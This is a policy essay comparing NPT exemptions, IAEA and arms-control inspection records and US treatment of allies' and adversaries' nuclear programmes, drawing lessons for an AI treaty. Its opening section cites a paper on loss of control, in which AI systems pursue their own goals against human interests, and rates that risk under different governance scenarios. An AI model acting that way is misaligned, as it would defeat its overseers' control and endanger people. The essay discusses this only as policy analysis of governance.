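The NPT was mainly meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb, so it could exempt the five that already had it and still serve most of its purpose. Whether an AI agreement could do the same depends on which danger it is meant to prevent.

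*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals against human interests, from misuse, in which people use AI to cause catastrophic harm, for example with biological weapons. In one scenario, the US government races ahead with a national project and tries to control AI development worldwide. The paper rates the risk of misuse in this scenario as low, because few others would have the technology, but the risk of loss of control as high. It rates both risks as low under a coordinated halt. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development.

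If loss of control is the main danger, an agreement that exempts the leading developers leaves out the main source of risk. A country without enough chips to train a frontier model adds little safety by promising not to train one. In the numerical example, suppose that 18 of the 20 points the weaker states gain come from the great power's restraint, and that the exemption removes them. Even if all ten still complied, the total would be 8, half of what full membership would produce.

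If the great power thinks its own models might escape control, it also has a reason to stop training them, so a limit would be less of a burden. If that burden fell from 14 to below 10, it would join without an exemption. A government that dismissed the danger would still demand one.

The nuclear argument applies better to the risk that many actors will misuse AI. Two governments that secured their best models and stopped others from building equivalents could reduce the number of people able to misuse them, even if the two went on training larger ones. But their own models can be misused too. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets (Dodge and Hochberg 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*). Exempting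 the two governments from a limit on training would therefore be easier to defend than exempting them from duties to secure their models and monitor their use.

### A pact between the two leaders

Realists can reply that great powers need control over an agreement more than exemption from its limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would stop advancing towards superintelligence and keep everyone else from pursuing it. The two would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and each would check the other's compliance by its own means. Other states would have less say, but the limits would bind the two powers as well.

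Such a pact would answer the objection about the source of risk if both leading states kept to it. Each would have to watch and punish the other, since nobody else could. This would work as long as each feared the other's progress more than it wanted its own. If both decided to resume training, the excluded states could do little to stop them. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" means and what they would gain from restraint. The American and Chinese governments have held talks, but neither has accepted a limit on its own frontier models.

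Dodge and Hochberg think even an agreement between two powers would fail. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules, and they see no way to inspect a technology with so many ordinary uses. They say the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge AI work in autocratic states is "essentially zero". They would rather the United States forgo an agreement and deny chips, software and expertise to China and its allies.

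Their alternative also needs other countries to cooperate. The United States does not control every link in the chip supply chain, so Dodge and Hochberg call for pressure on its allies. They also describe how chips get past the controls, including a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A government that gives up on a treaty still has to persuade or force other states to police its restrictions, and those states may be less willing if they had no part in writing the rules.

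## What treaty texts and inspection records show about unequal duties

Realists expect great powers to demand privileges. Inspection is a good area in which to measure these privileges, because treaty texts specify who must open which sites and inspectors record where they go.

### Who opens what under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A member without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities, on its territory or anywhere under its control, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024). The five nuclear-weapon states sign "voluntary offer" agreements instead. Each gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, the IAEA picks some to inspect, and the state may later withdraw material from safeguards under the agreement's terms. The American agreement lets the United States add or remove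 facilities "as it deems appropriate", according to *IAEA Safeguards*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Ten of the facilities under safeguards that year were in the five nuclear-weapon states, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026). Only one of them was a power reactor, although these five states run more than half of the world's power reactors. The number of verification activities worldwide was again close to 3,000 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

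| State | What it offers | Facilities under safeguards, 2024 | Inspectors' access under its Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Close to 300 facilities | 1 | Similar to non-nuclear members', with a security exclusion |
| United Kingdom | All civilian material, with security exceptions | 3 | Limited |
| France | 17 facilities | 3 | Limited |
| China | Limited selection | 2 | None |
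| Russia | Limited selection | 1 | None |
| Members without nuclear weapons | All material in peaceful use | Nearly all the rest | Full, if they have accepted the protocol |

The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections in each nuclear-weapon state, but some of the governments do. France reported 10 visits in 2024, and the United Kingdom reported 37 inspections. Inspectors have made over 700 visits to about 20 facilities in the United States since 1981, according to *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*.

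The IAEA's findings are unequal too. For a country with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, it can conclude that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. For the five nuclear-weapon states, it concludes only that material at the selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or was withdrawn from safeguards as the agreements allow. The IAEA reported no such withdrawals in 2023 from the selected facilities in France, Russia and the United Kingdom, but did not say the same for China or the United States.

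These low figures do not show that the five turned inspectors away, because the IAEA chooses the sites and has little reason to choose more. Checking that a French reactor's plutonium stays out of bombs achieves little when France may lawfully make bombs from other plutonium. The IAEA therefore selects facilities for other reasons, such as to test new equipment or to check material more cheaply before a nuclear-weapon state ships it to a country under full safeguards.

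The United States made its offer to show other countries that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at an economic disadvantage, according to the NRC. Operators under inspection have to keep records, host inspectors and risk exposing trade secrets. Inspectors choose so few of the almost 300 facilities offered that most American operators carry little of this burden, so it is shared less equally than the size of the offer suggests.

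The inspection burden is also uneven among countries without nuclear weapons, for reasons the rules recognise. The IAEA estimates how quickly each country could obtain material for a bomb, and inspects the shortest and most sensitive routes to that material more often. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes this as a way to "differentiate between States without discrimination". The IAEA has not yet assessed whether to apply the newest version of the method to the five nuclear-weapon states.

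Countries with hardly any nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures. Inspections therefore fall most heavily on industrial countries such as Japan, Germany and Canada, all American allies. The NPT treats states unequally based on whether they have the bomb, rather than on how strong they are in general.

### Security exemptions in American law

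All five nuclear-weapon states have an Additional Protocol. The American one gives inspectors the widest access of the five, but Article 1(b) contains a "National Security Exclusion". According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an official analysis of the text, the United States can refuse to apply the protocol wherever it would give inspectors access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to locations and information associated with them. The American defence procurement rule *National security exclusion* states that the country may declare these exclusions "unilaterally".

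Congress wrote the exclusion into domestic law. The U.S. Code bars any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance from being declared or inspected under the protocol. It also restricts wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect air, water or soil across a region to find traces of hidden nuclear work. The president must first find, among other things, that the sampling will not give the IAEA access to sensitive places or information.

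A country without nuclear weapons can also protect some secrets. It can cover equipment or restrict an inspector's route, but it cannot remove a site from the protocol on its own. Environmental samples can also seriously harm such a country. The IAEA's long dispute with Iran over undeclared work is based partly on man-made uranium particles that inspectors found at places Iran had not declared.

The American exclusion does little damage to the NPT's purpose, because the protocol exists to find secret weapons programmes and the United States is allowed to have weapons. Congress described American participation as "completely voluntary" in *22 USC 8101*. Under a compute cap that bound every member, the same clause would let a government train a forbidden model at an excluded site.

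The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members and has no privileged class. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The country cannot refuse, and inspectors can arrive with as little as 12 hours' warning (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). But under the 1998 American law that put the convention into effect, the president "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" on finding a possible threat to national security (U.S. Code). The law also keeps samples in the country, so inspectors could not send them to an independent laboratory abroad.

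The IAEA agreed to the nuclear exclusion when it signed the American protocol, but the other members of the chemical convention never agreed to the president's veto. Under the general law of treaties, a state cannot use its own statute as an excuse for breaking a treaty, so refusing a challenge inspection would still be a violation. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so it remains unclear whether any president would risk refusing one. The American statute has still done some harm by giving other governments a model for their own exemptions.

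States can also limit inspection by controlling who inspects. The U.S. Code lets the president object to individual chemical weapons inspectors, and no court can review the objection. In 2023, Iran used a similar power under its safeguards agreement to withdraw its approval of several experienced IAEA inspectors. The IAEA complained that this "directly and seriously" affected its work, especially at enrichment plants. Iran's government called such cancellations "completely normal". The legal powers are alike, but Iran used its power against people who were inspecting its most sensitive sites while questions about undeclared work remained open. Criticising Iran for this was therefore not in itself a double standard.

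### Fuel for submarines

The NPT bars most countries from nuclear explosives, but not from other military uses of nuclear energy, such as submarine engines. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement therefore lets a country exempt nuclear material from ordinary safeguards while using it for a permitted military purpose. The country must promise not to use the material in weapons, agree with the IAEA on how long the exemption lasts, and report the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. Safeguards apply again once the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA has no power to approve the military activity or to demand secret details about it.

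No country had used this provision when Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced their AUKUS partnership in 2021. Australia is due to receive three American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s and later to build its own. American and British naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, so Australia, which has no nuclear weapons, would hold enough material for several bombs outside ordinary inspection. It has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for the submarines, and will receive the reactors as sealed units.

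In the dispute that followed, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, China wanted all IAEA members to discuss the arrangement on an equal footing, and had it placed on the agenda of the agency's 2025 General Conference. Russia and Pakistan also called for wider talks. Egypt warned that the terms would set a precedent and asked for "non-discrimination". Australia called the agenda item "politically motivated" and insisted on the IAEA's authority to negotiate safeguards with each state in confidence. China and Russia have an obvious strategic interest in obstructing the submarines. Both also run nuclear submarines and, as nuclear-weapon states, do not have to account to the IAEA for the fuel.

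Brazil is also building a nuclear-powered submarine, and began cutting steel for it in October 2023. It is discussing special procedures with the IAEA, Argentina and the inspectorate that Brazil and Argentina run jointly. Comparing its terms with Australia's would be a fair test of favouritism, but the two cases have relevant differences. Brazil enriches its own uranium and has declined to sign an Additional Protocol, which is a reason to inspect it more closely. Australia has a protocol and a clean record, but its fuel would be far easier to turn into a bomb than the low-enriched uranium Brazil plans to use. If Brazil's terms turned out stricter overall, the IAEA would need to show how these technical differences explain them. Otherwise, Brazil could attribute the stricter terms to Australia's alliances.

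Other countries have reason to watch what terms the IAEA gives Australia. In November 2025 the United States announced its approval for South Korea to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and said it would help find fuel. Iran argued the same year that the NPT does not prohibit states without nuclear weapons from running naval reactors. If Australia's terms are loose, the IAEA will find it harder to refuse the same terms to Iran.

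### When the strongest states inspected each other

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted far more intrusive inspection when each could inspect the other. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and fewer later. Each could also keep a permanent team outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The United States set up an agency in 1988 to carry out its inspections and escort Soviet inspectors at American sites.

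The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, applied similar methods to long-range weapons. Wasil and colleagues report that inspectors from the other country kept watch around the clock at certain plants and could check any vehicle or container large enough to hold a restricted item. The heaviest duties in these treaties fell on the two most powerful states. In the INF Treaty, the heavier duty fell on the Soviet Union, which had more missiles to destroy. It gave up 1,846, and the United States gave up 846.

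New START, which came into force in 2011, dropped the permanent teams but allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could take place at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could pick a missile and check how many warheads it carried. The other eight covered places with only non-deployed weapons. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before pausing them in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic.

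The IAEA has made 700 visits to American facilities since 1981, somewhat under 20 a year on average, so Russian inspectors did not come much more often than the IAEA's. But the Russians saw missiles that were ready to fire, while IAEA inspectors saw civilian plants and nuclear material that the American government had cleared for inspection.

Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers, but neither could send anyone to check. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Russia offered to observe the central limits for one more year, but Washington had not reciprocated when the think tank BASIC reviewed the year's diplomacy in *A Broken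 Bargain?*.

Great powers have thus accepted intrusive inspection from an equal more readily than from an international body. One reason is that an equal can be inspected in return. Each visit by Russians to an American base gave Americans the right to visit a Russian one, and either side could stop if the other cheated. An IAEA inspection of an American plant doesn't give Washington the right to inspect a rival. A better reason than self-interest is Article I of the NPT, which forbids the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to help anyone else acquire the bomb. An international team might include people from countries that want one, whereas Russian inspectors came from a country that already knew how to build warheads.

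The chemical convention is an exception. Russia and the United States declared the largest stockpiles, and both let international inspectors watch them destroy their weapons, Russia until 2017 and the United States until July 2023. Both had already decided to give these weapons up, so inspection threatened no capability they meant to keep. Judging from these few cases, great powers seem to resist international inspectors mainly where they intend to keep the weapon.

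This suggests that the United States and China would let each other into their data centres before they let in a global AI inspectorate. Mutual inspection could hold both countries to a limit, which the NPT's voluntary offers were never meant to do. But other countries would have to trust the two governments' accounts of what the inspectors found, because such arrangements tend to be confidential, as the START I compliance commission's meetings were. They would also lose this assurance whenever the two leaders quarrelled. By contrast, IAEA safeguards in Russia, though narrow, were still in place at one facility in 2024, after New START's inspections had stopped.

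Treaty texts and inspection counts cannot show how the rules were enforced. Syria signed the same kind of safeguards agreement as Iran, and the IAEA's board reported Syria to the UN Security Council in 2011. The Council had imposed sanctions on Iran but took no action against Syria. Israel had already bombed Syria's suspected reactor, and Russia was protecting the Syrian government.

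## How the United States treated nuclear programmes of allies and adversaries

The United States has done more than any other government to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons. It has also released many of its older records, so researchers can compare what American officials knew about a nuclear programme with what they did about it. Critics say the United States punished adversaries for their nuclear programmes but not allies.

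Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they did not break it by building bombs. Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran had all joined, and the IAEA found each of them in breach of its safeguards agreement. Some of the difference in how the United States treated these countries may therefore reflect their treaty obligations rather than their relations with Washington. For countries outside the treaty, favouritism would mean that Washington applied its own laws and policies unevenly.

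### Friends that kept their programmes

Israel had a nuclear device by 1967, but American officials concluded only in 1968 and 1969 that an Israeli bomb was imminent, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). The State Department and the Pentagon agreed that Israel should join the NPT and stop developing nuclear weapons. The Pentagon also wanted to hold back Phantom fighter jets that Israel had already bought. Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard warned in July 1969 that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" with it, according to documents that Burr and Cohen (2014) published.

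President Nixon refused to use the delivery of Phantom jets to Israel as leverage over its nuclear programme. On 26 September 1969 he met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone, and historians have found no record of what they agreed. Later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test or announce a weapon, and that Nixon dropped the pressure in return. In February 1970 Israel's ambassador told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that Israel would not sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The White House then ended the yearly visits by American experts to Israel's reactor at Dimona. By 1975 American intelligence was convinced that Israel had the bomb, but the State Department would not tell Congress this.

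Kissinger had advised Nixon that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Cancelling the jets would also have been politically disastrous for Nixon at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*. Other countries also benefited from Nixon's lack of interest in the treaty. In February 1969 he had told his officials not to plan to pressure any country to join it.

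In Pakistan's case, Congress had tried to limit the president's discretion. The 1976 Symington amendment barred aid to countries outside the NPT that started enriching uranium for weapons. President Carter cut off aid in 1979 after the discovery of Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to the nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being", according to a reviewer in the forum introduced by Maddux. In 1981 the Reagan administration and Congress agreed to waive the amendment for Pakistan.

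Congress passed two more laws in 1985. The Pressler amendment made aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. The Solarz amendment cut off aid to countries that illegally bought bomb materials in the United States. Reagan certified Pakistan in October 1986, although intelligence reports described dramatic progress towards a weapon, according to a press account, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*.

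In July 1987 American agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy beryllium and a special steel used in centrifuges. The following month a senior American diplomat told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that the Kahuta plant had enriched uranium above 90 per cent, which is weapons grade. Zia, who had promised Reagan to stay below 5 per cent, laughed off the charge, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). The head of the US arms control agency wanted to stop aid to Pakistan, but the State Department feared that this would weaken Reagan in talks with Moscow over Afghanistan, and the aid continued. In November, Secretary of State George Shultz advised Reagan to certify Pakistan again, according to a summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

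The certificates that Pakistan had no nuclear device may have been literally true if it had not assembled one. President George H. W. Bush signed another in October 1989, eight months after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan, but refused in October 1990, and most aid stopped. The timing suggests that the war had protected Pakistan from losing aid, but Pakistan's programme had also advanced, so even a president who ignored Afghanistan might have found it harder to certify in 1990 than in 1986.

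Strict laws did not prevent this leniency. Representative James Leach complained in 1987 that the Solarz amendment put the administration in such a difficult position that a national security waiver was "virtually inevitable". He suggested smaller penalties, such as cutting part of the aid.

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The United States protested mildly and kept shipping fuel for an Indian power station, but it also helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules. In 1992 the group made major nuclear exports conditional on the buyer accepting safeguards on all its nuclear material.

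The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules barred nuclear exports to India unless it opened all its nuclear sites to IAEA inspection, which it could not do without giving up its weapons. On 6 September 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian sites from its military ones, let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones and continue its halt on testing. Pakistan wanted the same exemption and did not get it. The two countries are closely comparable, since neither had joined the NPT and both came under American sanctions after testing weapons in May 1998. But the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so the suppliers had a reason to treat Pakistan differently besides India's value to Washington as a counterweight to China.

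### Adversaries under pressure

| Country | What it did | What Washington knew | Main responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Ran a secret weapons programme while in the NPT | Little about its size before the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003 it wrongly believed Iraq had revived the programme | UN-ordered dismantling under sanctions from 1991, American-led invasion in March 2003 |
| Libya | Secretly bought centrifuges and a bomb design from Khan's network | A good deal, from spying on the network. Western governments stopped a shipment in October 2003 | Negotiated disarmament from December 2003, then an end to American sanctions |
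| North Korea | Hid plutonium work, announced it was leaving the NPT in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 | By 1993, that North Korea had misreported its plutonium | Offer of two power reactors in 1994, UN sanctions from 2006 |
| Iran | Hid enrichment work for about 18 years | In March 2025, that Iran was enriching far beyond civilian needs but was not building a weapon | UN sanctions from 2006 to 2016 and again from September 2025, American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, war in 2026 |

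The United States responded most harshly to Iraq, which no longer had a nuclear programme. The IAEA told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that it had found no evidence of renewed nuclear weapons work, and the United States invaded two weeks later. It had treated Israel less harshly, although American officials believed in 1969 that Israel had all the parts of a bomb. However, Iraq had lied to inspectors for years and invaded two neighbours, and the Bush administration had other reasons for the war.

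The United States did not treat all adversaries harshly. It offered North Korea new reactors in exchange for a freeze, even though the IAEA had found it in breach. It may have refrained from attacking because North Korea could have shelled Seoul in response. When Libya gave up its programme, the IAEA's board found it in breach but reported it to the Security Council for information only, as the agency had done with Romania.

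### Allies that had to stop

The United States also forced friendly governments to give up nuclear work. In the early 1970s, South Korea arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. American officials threatened to withhold support for its power reactors and warned that the whole security relationship was at risk. South Korea cancelled the order in January 1976. Taiwan had to dismantle plutonium equipment in 1977. In January 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear official defected with evidence that the work had continued, the Reagan administration made Taiwan shut down its research reactor. The administration had just certified for another year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device.

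Gene Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that the United States used threats as well as protection to keep West Germany from building a bomb. The usual explanation is that American protection made a German bomb unnecessary, but a protected country may still want its own because it cannot be sure that its protector would fight a nuclear war on its behalf. Gerzhoy argues that the protector therefore threatens to abandon the ally if it seeks a bomb and promises firmer protection if it doesn't. This works when the ally depends on the protector for its defence and has no good substitute. West Germany depended on American troops, and successive administrations used the possibility of withdrawing them to get Bonn to accept nuclear limits. It signed the NPT in November 1969.

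Nicholas Miller extends the argument to economic pressure in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He argues that once the laws of the late 1970s made the threat of sanctions credible, most governments that relied heavily on American trade, aid or arms never started a nuclear weapons programme. The governments that did start one, such as North Korea's, mostly had little to lose, so sanctions usually failed once Washington imposed them. A list of countries under sanctions would therefore contain mostly adversaries even if Washington threatened everyone equally.

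Miller's argument doesn't explain why Nixon chose not to threaten Israel, even though Israel badly wanted American jets. In *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) reject the view that the United States did little about the Israeli, Pakistani and South African nuclear programmes. They show that it tried to stop all three and, when it failed, tried to prevent tests and further steps towards usable weapons. In 1977, for example, it joined other governments in pressing South Africa to abandon a planned nuclear test. This policy was still looser than the one it applied to South Korea or Taiwan. Julia Macdonald concludes in Maddux's forum that the article does not completely overturn the view that the United States was less tough on its most valuable allies.

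The allies that had to stop also differed from those that kept their programmes. South Korea had only ordered its plutonium plant, while Israel's bomb was nearly complete by the time American officials agreed that it was a problem. The United States could also threaten to withdraw some 40,000 troops from South Korea, but it had none in Israel. India's nuclear test had made the United States stricter by the time it confronted South Korea.

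In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book, the historian Jayita Sarkar suggests another possible source of bias. The Chinese and Indian tests made American officials fear that other countries would follow, but the British and French tests and Israel's programme did not cause the same alarm. Sarkar asks whether this difference had a "North-South dimension". China was a communist enemy in 1964, but India was a democracy outside both blocs, so hostility alone does not explain the alarm over both tests.

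### The IAEA's board and undeclared nuclear work

In 2004 and 2005 the IAEA's board, made up of 35 governments, considered undeclared work in South Korea, Egypt and Iran.

South Korea told the IAEA in August 2004 that scientists at a government institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They made about 0.2 grams, some of it enriched to as much as 77 per cent. Other scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern in November 2004 but made no finding of non-compliance. In February 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare uranium and several past experiments, and the board again made no finding of non-compliance. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. South Korea was an American ally, Egypt received large amounts of American aid,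 and Iran was an American adversary.

Pierre Goldschmidt ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* (2009), he argues that the agency's board should have found South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance too, and reported them to the Security Council for information. By not making that finding, the board set a precedent that other countries could use in their own defence. Goldschmidt wants inspectors to judge breaches on technical grounds and governments to decide how to respond.

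Defenders of the board point to scale and concealment. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, more than 100,000 times what the South Koreans made. Iran was building a plant for about 50,000 centrifuges, had hidden its work for 18 years and had changed its story when inspectors found evidence. The board had also been patient with Iran. It knew of the main breaches by November 2003 but waited almost two years while Britain, France and Germany negotiated.

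These differences justify a tougher response to Iran, but not the board's failure to make a finding against the other two. A country's duty to declare its nuclear material does not depend on whether it has enough for a bomb. A finding against all three, followed by different consequences, would have had little downside for the board and made the treatment of Iran easier to defend.

### The 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia

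In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation. The United States was at war with Iran at the time, partly over Iran's nuclear programme. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, had said in 2018 that his country would build a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

Before Saudi Arabia can enrich uranium under the agreement, the two governments must spend two years studying whether enrichment there makes sense, and then agree in writing. Any plant using American technology could enrich to 5 per cent, or up to 20 per cent after a second study. Most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done by 20 per cent. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that opposes the agreement. One proposal is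 a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run without letting Saudis see the technology. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment without the United States after ten years if such a plant is rejected in the study.

Saudi Arabia also does not have to accept the Additional Protocol. A separate safeguards agreement gives IAEA inspectors access to sites where it and the United States cooperate, with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if the inspectors are already there. It does not give them access to undeclared sites, or to uranium mines and centrifuge workshops that Saudi Arabia runs alone. In 2020 President Trump told the IAEA's members that all countries should adopt the protocol. The non-binding export guidelines that the United States promoted in 2011 also make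 the protocol, or a comparable arrangement, a condition for selling enrichment technology.

The administration told Congress that American involvement would keep strategic competitors out of the Saudi programme and help restore American leadership in the nuclear market, according to Davenport's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* (2026). The Arms Control Association doubts that Russia or China would supply enrichment technology instead, because neither has done so, though both already do nuclear work with the kingdom.

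On 23 July, a day after announcing the US-Saudi nuclear agreement, Trump wrote that it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, and that there would be "no enrichment of material". Neither condition is in the text. A Saudi official replied that the agreement "was signed", so there was "nothing to renegotiate", according to a brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), *Trump Throws Cold Water on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The administration sent the agreement to Congress unchanged on 24 August. In early December the White House still said cooperation would go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joined the accords, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

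Such an agreement takes effect after a 90-day review unless both houses of Congress vote to block it, and the president can veto their decision. Democrats introduced blocking resolutions in both houses. On 8 December the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up its resolution, though three Republicans voted to take it up. Al-Monitor's *Senate rejects bid to block US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reported that the result cleared the way for the agreement to enter into force that month. The new Congress could still attach conditions to exports.

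Critics contrast these terms with what Washington demands of Iran. In a November 2026 brief urging the Senate to reject the agreement, the Arms Control Association argued that Iran will not give up enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol while Saudi Arabia escapes similar standards. FDD, which takes a hard line on Iran, agrees that the Saudi terms would make a deal with Iran much harder. It wants Washington to ban new enrichment throughout the region. Andrew Leber offers a political explanation in *What We Know About the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Leber and Menton, 2026), arguing that concessions like this one help keep the Gulf monarchies on America's side during the war.

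The comparison between Saudi Arabia and Iran is weak, however. Iran hid its enrichment for years and later built up a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Saudi Arabia has no enrichment plant, and there is no evidence that it has broken the NPT. Both claim a right under the treaty to enrich for peaceful purposes, a claim the United States has long disputed. The greater worry is that, without the Additional Protocol, inspectors would be less likely to discover a future Saudi breach.

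The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a fairer comparison for Saudi Arabia, as it is also a Gulf partner of the United States with no record of violations. In its 2009 agreement with Washington, the UAE gave up enrichment and accepted the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia held out for better terms and got them. The UAE's agreement lets it seek new terms if a neighbour gets better ones. Washington also dropped its opposition to South Korean enrichment in November 2025, though it did not offer American technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects that the Saudi terms could lead other countries to ask for the same.

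### What matched cases can and cannot show

Some of the best evidence comes from how Washington treated the same country as relations changed. In the mid-1970s, when the Shah was an ally, the Ford administration was willing to consider a plutonium plant in Iran under multinational control. After the 1979 revolution, Washington opposed even a Russian-built power reactor there. It helped Iraq against Iran in the 1980s, then made Iraq's disarmament a war aim. These comparisons hold geography and much else constant. But the countries' conduct also changed, and American export policy became stricter for everyone after India's nuclear test.

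Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. In the winter of 1987–88, the Reagan administration certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device, which allowed aid to continue, but pressed Taiwan into shutting down a research reactor. Taiwan had accepted the NPT's duties, relied on American arms and had no role in the war in Afghanistan, and any of these differences could explain its stricter treatment. With only about a dozen cases, historians cannot separate the effects of alliance from those of treaty membership, dependence on the United States, a programme's progress and a country's ability to retaliate.

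American officials wrote in 1987 that they were reluctant to penalise Pakistan because of the war in Afghanistan, which had nothing to do with Pakistan's nuclear conduct. This record of their motives is better evidence of selective enforcement than any comparison of outcomes, even though American law let the president waive some penalties for national security. Comparable records are not available for every case. Nobody has found minutes of Nixon's talk with Meir, and two side letters to the Saudi agreement remain secret.

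Friendship with Washington was not enough to protect a nuclear programme, since South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany all had to stop theirs. American records explain American decisions, but they cannot show whether leniency towards Israel or Pakistan made other governments less willing to obey the NPT. Egypt has complained about Israel's weapons for decades but has not built any of its own.

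## Protest against unequal nuclear rules, and whether it changed behaviour

Many governments object that the NPT lets some countries keep nuclear weapons and bans the rest from building them, yet nearly all of these governments have obeyed the ban. Some have protested by refusing stricter inspections, and most of the world's countries have backed a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. India, which went furthest, never joined the NPT and defended its 1998 weapons tests by calling the system "nuclear apartheid".

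### India and "nuclear apartheid"

India first made its case at disarmament talks in Geneva, where the United States and the Soviet Union presented drafts of a treaty in 1965. China had tested its first bomb the year before. The Indian delegation wanted the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals and protect countries without the bomb, according to *NPT@50*, from the Indian think tank IDSA. India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, denied that his country was asking for a reward for restraint. "Nobody wants any compensation," he told the ENDC, the committee that held the talks. In 1967 Trivedi said that countries could tolerate "apartheid" in weapons but not in peaceful nuclear technology.

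A secret Indian memorandum, *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'* (Husain, 1968), casts doubt on part of this case. It listed India's four public objections to the treaty: that it did not stop existing arsenals from growing, had no firm link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful nuclear work, and imposed inspection only on countries without the bomb. Husain called the first objection "purely tactical". He wanted to mention the inspection complaint only lightly, because pressing it would mainly embarrass the Soviet Union. He also thought India's distinction between peaceful nuclear explosions and weapons tests was scientifically untenable, but India still called its own 1974 test a peaceful explosion.

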